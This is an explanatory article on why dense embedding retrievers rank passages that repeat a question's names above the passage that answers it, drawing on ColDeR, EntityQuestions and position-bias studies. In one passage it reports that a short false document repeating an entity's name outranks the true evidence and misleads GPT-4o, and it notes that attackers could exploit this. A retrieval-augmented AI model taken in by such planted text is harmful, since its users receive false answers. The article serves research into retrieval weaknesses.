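# Why Dense Embedding Retrievers Rank Lexically Overlapping Passages Above the Passage That Answers the Question

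## How a dense retriever scores a passage

Dense retrieval searches a collection of texts by closeness of meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network converts the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, all the same length. The system then returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's vector. Many systems that let a language model look things up before it replies use this method, either alone or alongside older word-matching search.

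Question answering systems usually have two stages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used English Wikipedia as their corpus, the body of text to search, and split its articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. For each question, a retriever picks a small number of these passages, typically 20 to 100, and a second model, the reader, extracts the answer from them.

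The reader model receives only the top-ranked passages, sometimes far fewer than 20. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes a system for nuclear licensing questions in which the language model receives only the four best-scoring chunks of text, up to 7,000 characters in all, so an answer ranked fifth is left out. The order at the top of the list therefore matters, and dense retrievers often rank a passage that repeats the question's names and subject above the passage that contains the answer.

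### Words, topic and answer

In an invented example, someone asks "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?" and the corpus holds two passages.

> Passage A: The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge in Washington State with a main span of 2,800 feet. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened to traffic on 1 July 1940.

> Passage B: A steady wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting from side to side. Each twist changed how the air pushed on the roadway, which made the next twist larger, until the cables gave way and the centre span fell.

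The question has seven words. Passage A contains four of them ("the", "Tacoma", "Narrows", "Bridge") and passage B contains one ("the"). Without the common words "why", "did" and "the", A contains three of the remaining four and B contains none. This share is the lexical overlap. Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, count it as the number of tokens that occur in both the question and the passage, where a token is a word or word fragment that the model handles as one unit.

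Sharing a topic is a looser connection than sharing words. Both passages are about the same suspension bridge, but only B contains enough information to answer the question. This property, called answerability, cannot be determined from word counts or topic.

A passage that shares words with a question does not always answer it, and the passage that does may use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage saying that Sala Baker played the villain Sauron, which answers the question without using the phrase "bad guy". In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of passages that both share words with the question, though only one answers it. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", both passages open with the town's name and give the same facts about its population. One also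 says that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse, while the other says only which Italian province the town is in.

B and the Gonesse passage are answer-bearing passages, meaning they contain what someone needs to answer the question. A is a lexical distractor, a passage that shares the question's words or names without answering it. When a lexical distractor outranks the answer-bearing passage, the result is a lexical trap. Hofstätter and colleagues suggest distinguishing bad results that are related but not relevant from those that are completely off-topic. A lexical trap is the related kind, which is harder for a user to notice.

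The example puts B at a slight disadvantage. Karpukhin and colleagues put the title of the source article in front of every passage, so in their corpus B would have begun with the name of the bridge. Many collections have no titles, and a passage from the middle of a document can refer to "the deck" or "the company" for a hundred words without naming the bridge or the company.

### What word matching does with the example

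The standard word-matching formula is BM25, and it is worth seeing first because it makes no attempt at meaning. In the version built into Lucene, an open-source search library, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, set out term by term, the score of a passage $d$ for a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{w,d}}{f_{w,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

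The sum runs over the words $w$ of the question. $N$ is the number of passages in the corpus and $n_w$ the number that contain $w$, so the logarithm is large for a rare word and close to zero for a word found in nearly every passage. $f_{w,d}$ is how often $w$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and $L$ the average length. The second factor grows as a word repeats but never reaches 1, so the tenth mention adds much less than the second. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly that growth levels off, and $b$, between 0 and 1, controls how much long passages are penalized. Other papers print slightly different versions. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has an extra factor of $k_1+1$ in the numerator, which changes no ranking, and omits the "1 +" inside the logarithm, so a word found in more than half the passages lowers the score of any passage that contains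 it.

Suppose a corpus has 21 million passages averaging 100 words, and "Tacoma" occurs in 2,000 of them, "Narrows" in 1,500, "bridge" in 100,000 and "the" in 20 million (these passage counts are also invented). With the constants that Karpukhin and colleagues tuned, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, BM25 gives passage A a score of 18.7 and passage B a score of 0.04, all of it from "the". No values of the two constants would raise B's score above 0.05, because BM25 scores a passage only on the words it shares with the question.

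Dense retrieval ought to do better here, because an embedding model can in principle map "collapse" and "the centre span fell" to nearby vectors. This ability was much of the original argument for dense retrieval.

### From text to vector

A dense retriever encodes the question and the passages separately. Karpukhin and colleagues used two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained one on questions and the other on passages. The passage encoder runs over the whole corpus once and the system stores the resulting vectors, so only the question needs encoding at search time. This makes retrieval fast, but it also means that each passage's vector is fixed before the question is known. A passage about a bridge collapse, for example, has the same 768-number vector whether the user asks how long the bridge was or why it fell.

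BERT produces one vector per token, each adjusted for the surrounding words, and a further step called pooling reduces them to a single vector for the text. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker that the system puts at the start of every text. The two methods are similar, though. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) treats the marker's vector as approximately a weighted average of the token vectors, with weights supplied by the model's attention mechanism, whereas mean pooling weights every token equally.

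Nobody has settled which pooling method is best. In the tests for *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), mean pooling beat a learned attention pooling with many more parameters. *Negative Matters* (2025) reports scores on MTEB, a broad suite of embedding tests, of 65.41 for mean pooling, 64.97 for last-token pooling, and 65.80 and 65.87 for two adaptive methods. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, gained 0.8 points on a different and smaller benchmark by replacing first-token pooling with a learned method. These gaps are small, so a bad choice of pooling is unlikely to explain by itself why overlapping passages outrank the answer. But the scores are averages over whole test suites and could hide a larger difference on questions like the one about the bridge.

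Once question and passage each have a vector, $e_q$ and $e_p$, the score is either their dot product or their cosine:

$$s_{\text{dot}}(q,p)=\sum_{i} e_{q,i}\,e_{p,i}\qquad\qquad s_{\cos}(q,p)=\frac{\sum_{i} e_{q,i}\,e_{p,i}}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_p\rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The cosine divides that sum by the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. If all the vectors have length 1, the two scores are equal. Karpukhin and colleagues tried several similarity functions, found that they performed about equally well, and kept the dot product because it was the simplest.

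Comparing a question with 21 million passages to find the nearest ones takes about 16 billion multiplications when each vector has 768 numbers. Large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common shortcuts: grouping the vectors into clusters and searching only the nearby ones, linking the vectors into a graph and following its links, or compressing them to save memory. Any of these can miss a passage, but they don't cause the bias toward lexical overlap. Fayyaz and colleagues compared the raw scores of pairs of passages, without a search step, and still found that retrievers scored the wrong passage higher.

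### The bridge in three dimensions

Real vectors have hundreds of unnamed dimensions. For illustration, suppose there were only three, and that they measured how strongly a text points to a particular entity (here the bridge), to the general topic, and to a cause.

| Text | Entity | Topic | Cause | Cosine with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Passage A (name, length, date) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
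| Passage B (the twisting) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The dot product of the question with A is 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.95, and with B it is 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.73. Each of the three vectors has a squared length of 0.98, so dividing by 0.98 gives the cosines in the table. A scores higher entirely because of the entity column, which adds 0.72 to its dot product and 0.24 to B's. B scores 0.05 more than A on topic and 0.21 more on cause, but this doesn't close the gap because the question has so little weight on cause.

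Because A and B are equally long, it is easy to work out when B would win. Write the question's vector as (entity, topic, cause). B outranks A exactly when

$$0.7\times\text{cause}+0.1\times\text{topic}>0.6\times\text{entity}$$

Topic hardly affects the ranking because the two passages score almost the same on it. With entity at 0.8 and topic at 0.5, cause would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.61 for B to outscore A. If the question encoder had turned the same sentence into (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), B would score 1.00 and A 0.56. So with the passages' vectors fixed, B ranks first only if the word "why" shifts the question's vector heavily towards cause, even though three of the question's four content words name a bridge. Researchers disagree mostly about whether real encoders do this and how they could learn to.

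### What training optimises

The encoders get their weights from examples, by way of a contrastive loss. For a question $q$ and a passage $p^+$ that somebody has labelled as correct, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q,p^+)/t\big)}{\sum_{p\in P}\exp\big(s(q,p)/t\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $P$ is a set containing the correct passage and some wrong ones (the negatives), $\exp$ is the exponential function, $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $t$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the correct passage's share of the total for all the passages in $P$, and the loss is zero if that share is 1. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders over many thousands of examples to reduce the loss.

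Karpukhin and colleagues had no temperature in their formula, which is equivalent to $t=1$. That works for dot products, which can grow without limit, but cosines only range from −1 to 1. With 127 negatives and $t=1$, a model that gave the correct passage a cosine of 1 and every negative a cosine of −1 would still have a loss of 2.9. Abdallah and colleagues use $t=0.02$, at which raising a passage's cosine by 0.1 makes its term in the sum about 148 times larger.

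Most negatives, the wrong passages used in training, are already in the batch. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 128 questions at a time and used the correct passages of the other 127 as negatives for each question. They also added one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer.

In the toy example, with B as the correct passage, A as the only negative and a temperature of 0.02, the loss is 11.2. This is very large, so training would adjust the model strongly to reduce it. But training can make this correction only when $P$ contains a passage like A, which is why training uses hard negatives, non-answering passages chosen because they look relevant.

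### Models that compare word by word

Two other kinds of model keep more detail than a single vector per text. Late interaction, which the ColBERT model introduced in 2020, stores one vector for every token and scores a passage by

$$s_{\text{late}}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\,u_i\cdot u'_j$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are the question's token vectors and $u'_1,\dots,u'_n$ the passage's. Each question token finds its most similar token in the passage, and the scores of these best matches add up. It is not obvious that this rescues passage B. "Collapse" would presumably find a good partner in "fell", but "Tacoma", "Narrows" and "Bridge" all find near-perfect partners in A.

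Abdallah and colleagues fine-tuned a dense model and a late-interaction model from the same starting point on the same data. The dense model did better when a long query has to match as a whole, as in searching for arguments, and the late-interaction model did better when a single name or phrase determines which passage is relevant. Late interaction needs a bigger index and a more specialised search because, as *NeoMME* (2026) points out, ordinary nearest-neighbour indexes handle one vector per text, while late interaction compares two sets of vectors.

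The usual type of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage together as a single input, so the word "why" can affect how the network processes every word of passage B, and vice versa. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) points out that nothing can be computed in advance, because the output depends on the question. The model must run once for each pair of question and passage, and 21 million runs per question is impractical. Systems therefore use a fast retriever first and rerank only its best results. In the tests for *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), an embedding model fetched the top 100 candidates, and each of three rerankers improved on its ordering. Developers now release embedding models and rerankers together. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, presents both at 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and finds that adding the reranker improves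 retrieval accuracy and reduces the amount of text that an AI agent consumes.

First-stage recall caps the performance of reranking, as Hofstätter and colleagues note. If passages like A take up all 100 places and B ranks 140th, the reranker never processes B.

### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is Recall@k. When each question has one correct passage, Recall@k is the share of questions whose correct passage is in the first $k$ results, which is the same as Hit@k. Karpukhin and colleagues report a similar measure, top-k accuracy, which counts a question as a success if any of the first $k$ passages contains text that answers it, whether or not that passage is labelled as correct. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their dense retriever reached 78.4% at $k=20$, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

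The other common measure is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which depends on where the correct passages rank in the first ten results. With a single correct passage at rank $r$, it equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if $r \le 10$ and zero otherwise. This gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

Whether a lexical distractor ranked first lowers a retriever's score depends on the measure. Suppose the retriever ranks A, the distractor, first for the bridge question and B, the passage that answers it, second. Recall@1 is then 0, nDCG@10 is 0.63 and Recall@20 is 1. None of the three measures takes into account which wrong passage ranked first, so a passage about an unrelated subject in A's place would give the same scores.

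### Four views of the cause

Researchers have explained this ranking error in four ways that are hard to reconcile. Fayyaz and colleagues argue from their controlled pairs that repeated names and exact wording raise the similarity score more than the presence of the answer does. A nearly opposite view is that dense retrievers match words too little because their vectors lose some of the tokens of rare names, a failure that Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) call "token amnesia" in *What Are You Token About?*. A third explanation is that training never requires the model to distinguish an answer from another passage on the same subject if topic alone is enough to reject the negatives. The fourth is that a single fixed-length vector, computed before anyone asks a question, cannot hold everything that would make a passage the answer to each question people might ask of it.

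## The view that surface match outweighs the answer

On this view, a dense retriever scores a passage mostly by its surface features: whether it spells the name as the question does, how often and how early the name appears, and how little other text surrounds it. Containing the answer also raises the score, but by less. We cannot test this view with ordinary search results, because passages competing for first place usually differ in all these ways at once. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore built pairs of documents that differ in one property at a time, and released them as a dataset called ColDeR.

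### From marked-up facts to matched pairs

Fayyaz and colleagues built their experiment from Re-DocRED, a relation-extraction dataset of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). They wrote a question template for each of 51 relations, so this triple yields "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" and the tail entity is the answer. An earlier version of the dataset, DocRED, would have made the experiment unreliable because it left many true facts unmarked, so a sentence chosen for lacking the answer might have contained it.

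The tests use only questions for which exactly one sentence in the source document contains both the head entity and the answer. In the table below, E is this evidence sentence, H is a sentence that names the head entity without giving the answer, N is a sentence from the same document that mentions neither, and U is a sentence from an unrelated document. Each test has 250 questions.

| Test | Document 1 | Document 2 | Contains the answer |
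|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | E, then N sentences | H, then the same N sentences | Document 1 |
| Position | E, then N sentences | N sentences, with E later | Both |
| Literal name | Name in the question's form | Same text, name in another form | Both |
| Brevity | E alone | E, then N sentences | Both |
| Repetition | E, H, H | E, N, N | Both |
| Combined | Name, name, H | U, U, U, U, E, U, U, U, U | Document 2 |

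Four of the six tests compare two documents that both contain the answer, and measure how much a surface property changes the score. A lexical trap can occur only in the other two, the answer-presence and combined tests.

The choice of questions affects the results in two opposing ways. Every question asks for one fact about a named thing, such as when someone was born or who published a game, so the name makes up most of the question. That favours the finding that names dominate. But every evidence sentence also contains the name, unlike passage B in the bridge example, so the answer-bearing documents in ColDeR have an advantage over B.

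### The paired t-statistic

Different retrievers produce scores on different scales, so a raw gap of 0.5 may be large for one model and trivial for another. Fayyaz and colleagues put the gaps on a common footing with a paired t-test. For each question they subtract the score of document 2 from the score of document 1, which gives 250 differences $d_i$, and then compute

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

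where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. A positive $t$ means that document 1 scores higher on average.

With 250 pairs, $\sqrt{n}$ is 15.8, so a $t$ of 15.8 means that the average gap equals the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, document 1 then wins about 84% of the pairs. At $t=7.9$ it wins about 69%, and at $t=2$, which most researchers would accept as statistically significant, it wins only 55%. The statistic therefore measures how consistently one document outscores the other.

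### One property at a time

All the tests used the same six dense retrievers. Contriever was trained without human labels, on pairs of text fragments from the same document. The other five had supervised training: a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO (a large set of search queries with labelled passages), COCO-DR, RetroMAE, Dragon RoBERTa and Dragon+.

In the answer-presence test, the supervised models generally scored the document with the answer higher, and the two Dragon models did so most consistently. Contriever had a negative $t$, so on average it scored the document without the answer higher. Fayyaz and colleagues call the supervised models' ability to distinguish the documents acceptable but weaker than one would expect from a model built to find answers, although their abstract makes the stronger claim that retrievers favour surface features "all while ignoring the answer's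 presence!" Even this modest signal may not come from recognising that a sentence answers the question. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) held the subject and relation fixed and found that scores still shift towards whichever answer the model already expects.

The position test keeps the same words and changes only the order of the sentences, so BM25 would give both versions the same score. All six dense retrievers gave lower scores when the evidence sentence came later, though Dragon+ and RetroMAE were among the less affected.

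For the literal-name test, Fayyaz and colleagues made pairs of documents that differed only in how they named an entity. One document used the shortest name recorded in the dataset for every mention, such as "Seyhun", and the other used the longest, such as "Houshang Seyhoun". When the question used the short name, the document with the short name scored higher, with $t$ between 13.3 for Contriever and 17.2 for Dragon RoBERTa. If the score differences are normally distributed, that document won in roughly 80% to 86% of pairs. When the question used the long name, the preference for the matching document was stronger, with $t$ between 19.2 and 21.9.

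This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that exact strings matter. Both documents state the same facts about the same person, but the retriever scores one lower because the name is spelled differently. In a real collection, this would lower the score of a passage that contains the answer but uses a different form of the name, while a distractor that uses the question's spelling would be unaffected.

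The brevity test compares the evidence sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. For a question about which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, the short document contains only the sentence identifying it as an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the long one adds its air date and plot. Every model scored the short document higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to pooling, in which the unrelated sentences dilute the evidence.

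The effect of repetition is harder to isolate because longer documents tend to mention the entity more often. Fayyaz and colleagues first grouped documents by both length and number of mentions, and found that scores rose with mentions and fell with length. They then compared three-sentence documents that differed only in whether the two sentences after the evidence named the entity. The documents with more mentions scored higher, but this effect was smaller than those of brevity, literal match and position.

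### A second run, and a problem with the measure

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the four surface tests with 200 pairs each. They used the five supervised models and replaced the unsupervised Contriever with ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model. Of the 24 combinations of model and property, 21 showed a significant bias after correction for the number of tests. Goyal and colleagues also calculated how strongly scores correlated with each property across the benchmark.

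| Property | Mean size of $t$ | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 15.57 | 0.36 |
| Literal match | about 8.9 | 0.43 |
| Position | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Repetition | 5.17 | 0.21 |

The literal-match value of 8.9 follows from the overall mean of 8.72. The correlations are between the score and the document's length, the share of words it has in common with the question, the answer's position, and the frequency of the question's words. Brevity has the largest effect by $t$-statistic, but the share of common words correlates most strongly with the score. The answer's position ranks near the bottom on both measures.

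Goyal and colleagues also found that $t$ can be a misleading measure of bias. When they had a language model reword each question before the search, the mean size of $t$ fell from 8.72 to 4.02, but the correlation of the scores with answer position and with repetition went up. The reworded questions had made the scores noisier, which increases $\sigma$ and so reduces $t$, even if the retriever is just as sensitive to the property as before.

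Comparing $t$ across tests is also unreliable because the tests change the text by different amounts. Fayyaz and colleagues compare the five values and conclude that the biases often outweigh the answer, but the answer-presence test swaps one sentence, while the brevity test adds the whole rest of a document. Adding two sentences instead of ten would presumably give a smaller $t$ for brevity. To say that brevity outweighs the answer, one would need a common measure, such as the number of added sentences that cancels the answer's advantage.

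### Which tokens produce the score

Before running these tests, Fayyaz and colleagues looked at individual scores with DecompX, a method that splits a text's final vector into one contribution from each input token. If the question's vector is the sum of contributions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the passage's is the sum of $b_1,\dots,b_n$, the dot product splits as well:

$$s(q,p)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_i\cdot b_j$$

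Each term on the right pairs one question token with one passage token, so the whole score fits in a grid, which they drew as a heatmap. Every pair counts towards the total, unlike in late interaction.

In the published examples, most of the score comes from the cells that pair the entity's name in the question with the same name in the passage, and the answer contributes less. A different spelling of the name adds little, as when the question has "Esteban Gomez" and the passage has "Estevao Gomes." Mentions near the start of the passage contribute more than later ones, and each repetition adds to the total.

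Heatmaps of a few chosen examples illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it causes errors. The researchers' annotation of 60 retrieval failures is more useful for that, though the sample is small. They could give an error more than one label. The most common was a long document, with 33 errors (55%), then a missing answer with 19 (32%), literal mismatch with 11 (18%) and repetition with 6 (10%). Only 2 errors involved position. Exact wording therefore played a part in fewer than one in five errors, much less often than document length.

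### The combined test

The paper's best-known result comes from comparing a passage that combines the surface properties with a passage that contains the answer. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil (document 1) consists of the game's title, written twice, and a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. Document 2 has four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then the evidence sentence, which names Ubisoft as the publisher, then the same four sentences about Isa again.

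A retriever passes if it scores document 2 higher, and random guessing would pass half the time. The table also shows the dense models' results on an ordinary search with 7,170 questions over 105,925 documents from Re-DocRED.

| Model | Recall@10 in ordinary search | Evidence scored above foil, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.59 | 1 (0.4%) |
| RetroMAE | 0.55 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 2 (0.8%) |
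| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.59 | 2 (0.8%) |
| Dragon+ | 0.63 | 3 (1.2%) |
| COCO-DR | 0.53 | 6 (2.4%) |
| ColBERTv2 | | 19 (7.6%) |
| ReasonIR-8B | | 20 (8.0%) |

ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B each chose the foil more than nine times in ten, even though their designs might have helped them avoid it. ColBERTv2 stores a vector for each token, so the evidence sentence does not have to share one with the town of Isa. ReasonIR-8B has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it for questions that require reasoning. Goyal and colleagues reran three of the dense models and got almost the same results. RetroMAE preferred the passage with the evidence 0.0% of the time, the fine-tuned Contriever 0.8% and COCO-DR 2.0%.

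They also tried longer queries. In HyDE, a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever searches with that passage. With HyDE, COCO-DR passed 20.0% of the pairs, and 26.0% when they first trained the language model on the source document, which contains the answer. RetroMAE reached only 2.8% either way. Plain rewording, which had halved the $t$-statistic, did not change the pass rates of RetroMAE and Contriever and raised COCO-DR's to 3.6%.

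In ordinary search, the same models that almost never passed the combined test still put the right document in the first ten for 53% to 63% of questions, because few documents in a normal collection are built like the foil. Contriever failed even the answer-presence test, yet it did about as well as the supervised models in ordinary search. A retriever can evidently do fairly well on questions about a single named entity by finding documents about that entity.

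### What happens to the language model's answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then gave the documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the evidence document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the foil, the models were slightly less accurate than with no document, partly because they sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information.

The results were worse with a third version of the document, in which the researchers added a false evidence sentence to the foil. The sentence contained a plausible wrong answer from GPT-4o, such as Electronic Arts as the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*. Five of the six dense retrievers scored this document above the true evidence in all 250 pairs, and Contriever did so in 247. Fayyaz and colleagues report that giving the language model this document lowered its accuracy by 34% compared with giving it no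 document.

An attacker who can add pages to a collection could exploit this, since a short text that repeats a name and states a falsehood ranks above a longer text with the truth. The figure probably overstates ordinary harm. The prompt told the models to answer from the given document, so a false document was likely to produce a false answer. The models also received one document at a time, so they never had the correct passage alongside the false one.

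### Taking the combined test apart

The foil differs from the evidence document in at least four ways besides lacking the answer. It is much shorter, names the entity three times instead of once, does so at the very start, and contains nothing about an unrelated town. The test therefore shows that these properties together can outweigh the answer, but not that shared words alone can.

By the usual definition, the foil has no more lexical overlap with the question than the evidence document does. Both contain "Assassin's", "Creed" and "Unity", and neither contains "publisher". BM25 would still rank the foil first, because it also gives higher scores for repeated words and shorter documents. Suppose the foil has 15 words, the evidence document 200 and the average document 100. With the constants from the bridge example ($k_1=0.9$, $b=0.4$), each word of the title gets 0.83 of its maximum weight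 in the foil and 0.44 in the evidence document. The combined test therefore shows a weakness that dense retrievers share with plain word matching, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse they are than BM25.

Newer work makes it possible to estimate the effect of an answer's position in a passage. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left passages unaltered, arguing that inserting or moving sentences can create artificial text. They took 92,749 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that records where each answer begins, and sorted them by that position. The passages average 117 words. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 85.2 when the answer began within the first 100 characters to 71.1 when it began after the first 500. BM25's score rose from 76.6 to 79.5, so the questions with late answers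 were no harder to match by words. Two of the six embedding models, voyage-3-large and NV-Embed-v2, lost only two or three points.

The position of the answer matters more in longer documents. In a second test, on web texts of 500 to 1,024 words, ColBERTv2's score dropped from 88.7 for answers in the first third to 64.3 for answers in the last third. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, separated the effect of position from that of length by comparing only documents of similar length. They divided each document into 20 equal parts and measured how far each model's score for answers in the worst-scoring part fell below its score for answers in the best-scoring part. Across ten recent embedding models, the average shortfall was 18% in documents of up to 512 tokens and 41% in those of 1,537 to 2,048. Most of the models did best on early answers, but NV-Embed-v2 did best on late ones.

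The evidence documents in the combined test have nine sentences, which would normally put them in the shortest of these groups. Position alone looks far too weak to explain the failure rate of 92% to 99.6%, although that rate and the shortfall of a fifth in ranking quality are different measures.

Position bias is also easier to change than it seemed. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight language models as retrievers on questions whose answers sat at the beginning, middle or end of the document. Each retriever did best on answers in the position it had trained on. One of the eight, Qwen3-0.6B, scored an nDCG@10 of 0.672 on early answers after training on early answers, and 0.415 after training on late ones. On late answers, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones. Training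 on an even mix of positions cut sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. This matters for ColDeR because five of its six dense retrievers had supervised training, and in MS MARCO, the usual source of that training data, the relevant text tends to come early in the document.

ColDeR already contains a comparison that removes the two remaining factors, length and repetition. In its answer-presence test, the document without the answer opens with a sentence naming the entity, as the foil in the combined test does. But both documents in the answer-presence test put their key sentence first and follow it with the same neutral sentences. The supervised models mostly scored the document with the answer higher. They therefore do respond to the answer, but in the combined test the foil's shorter text and early, repeated use of the entity's name outweighed it.

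## The view that dense retrievers match words too little

Other researchers argue that dense retrievers match words too little. In their account, a dense retriever often loses a rare name or technical term when it compresses a question into one vector, and then returns passages about something else. BM25 would have found the right passage from the name alone. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, whose dense retriever, DPR, failed to pick out "Thoros of Myr" in the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" If this is the usual failure, word matching is the safer signal, and training a retriever to give names less weight would make it worse.

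### Simple questions about people and things

The best-known evidence comes from Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They took 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, and wrote a question template for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", with [E] standing for the entity. They used up to 1,000 facts per relation to build a test set called EntityQuestions, and measured retrievers' top-20 accuracy on it.

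On EntityQuestions, BM25 succeeded on 72.0% of the questions and DPR on 49.7%, averaged over the relations. On Natural Questions, the source of DPR's training data, DPR did better, with 80.1% against 64.4% for BM25. Training DPR on four question sets instead of one raised its EntityQuestions score only to 56.7%. The gap between BM25 and DPR varied widely from one relation to another.

| Question | DPR | BM25 |
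|---|---|---|
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 85.0 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1 | 72.6 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Which country was [E] created in? | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| Which country is [E] located in? | 64.2 | 61.5 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 73.0 |

The gaps were largest for questions about people, and DPR was slightly ahead on questions asking for an author or the country where something is located. One plausible reason is that book titles consist mostly of ordinary words, while a person's name may be a string the model has hardly ever processed.

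The results by frequency support that explanation. Sciavolino and colleagues sorted entities into eight groups by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most common entities but got worse quickly as entities became rarer. BM25's accuracy changed much less. DPR also generally did better on entities from its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

Their published failures look quite different from the ones in ColDeR. For "Where was Arve Furset born?", about a Norwegian jazz musician, DPR's first three passages were about Gard Agdi, a figure from Norse legend, a queen called Yrsa, and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For the American band Mason Proper, it returned passages on George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. For the television series *Veep*, its first two results were about Beep the Meep, an alien from *Doctor Who* comics. The passage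 on the surname Mason is a lexical distractor because it shares a word with the question, but the ones on Beep the Meep contain only a similarly spelled word. BM25 does not reward similar spelling, and few passages contain "Furset" or "Veep".

However, DPR can learn to handle rare names. Sciavolino and colleagues fine-tuned it on up to 8,000 facts from a single relation, with no token from the training facts appearing in the test facts. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%, and accuracy on creators rose from 54.1% to 80.0%, above BM25's 72.6%. The model had therefore learned to distinguish names that were not in its fine-tuning data.

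Most of the improvement came from the passage encoder. Updating only that encoder gave 72.8% on birthplaces, while updating only the question encoder gave 45.4%. Before fine-tuning, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions were clustered together, so a biography's vector presumably encoded the type of text more clearly than the person it described. But the improvement was narrow. The model fine-tuned on birthplaces fell from 80.1% to 62.8% on Natural Questions and averaged only 56.2% across EntityQuestions.

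### How far term matching departs from the ideal

A retriever can match words too much or too little, and EntityQuestions doesn't measure which. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, proposed a measure with a sign. It starts from the Robertson–Sparck Jones weight, an old formula for how well a word separates relevant documents from the rest:

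$$\mathrm{RSJ}_U(t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid R)\,\big(1-p(t\mid \bar R)\big)}{\big(1-p(t\mid R)\big)\,p(t\mid \bar R)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of documents that people judged relevant to the question, $\bar R$ is the rest of the collection, and $p(t\mid R)$ is the share of relevant documents that contain the word $t$. The weight is large when nearly all the relevant documents contain the word and almost no others do. Formal and colleagues then calculated a second weight, $\mathrm{RSJ}_S$, with the same formula but with the retriever's first 100 results in place of $R$. The difference is the measure:

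$$\Delta\mathrm{RSJ}(t)=\mathrm{RSJ}_S(t)-\mathrm{RSJ}_U(t)$$

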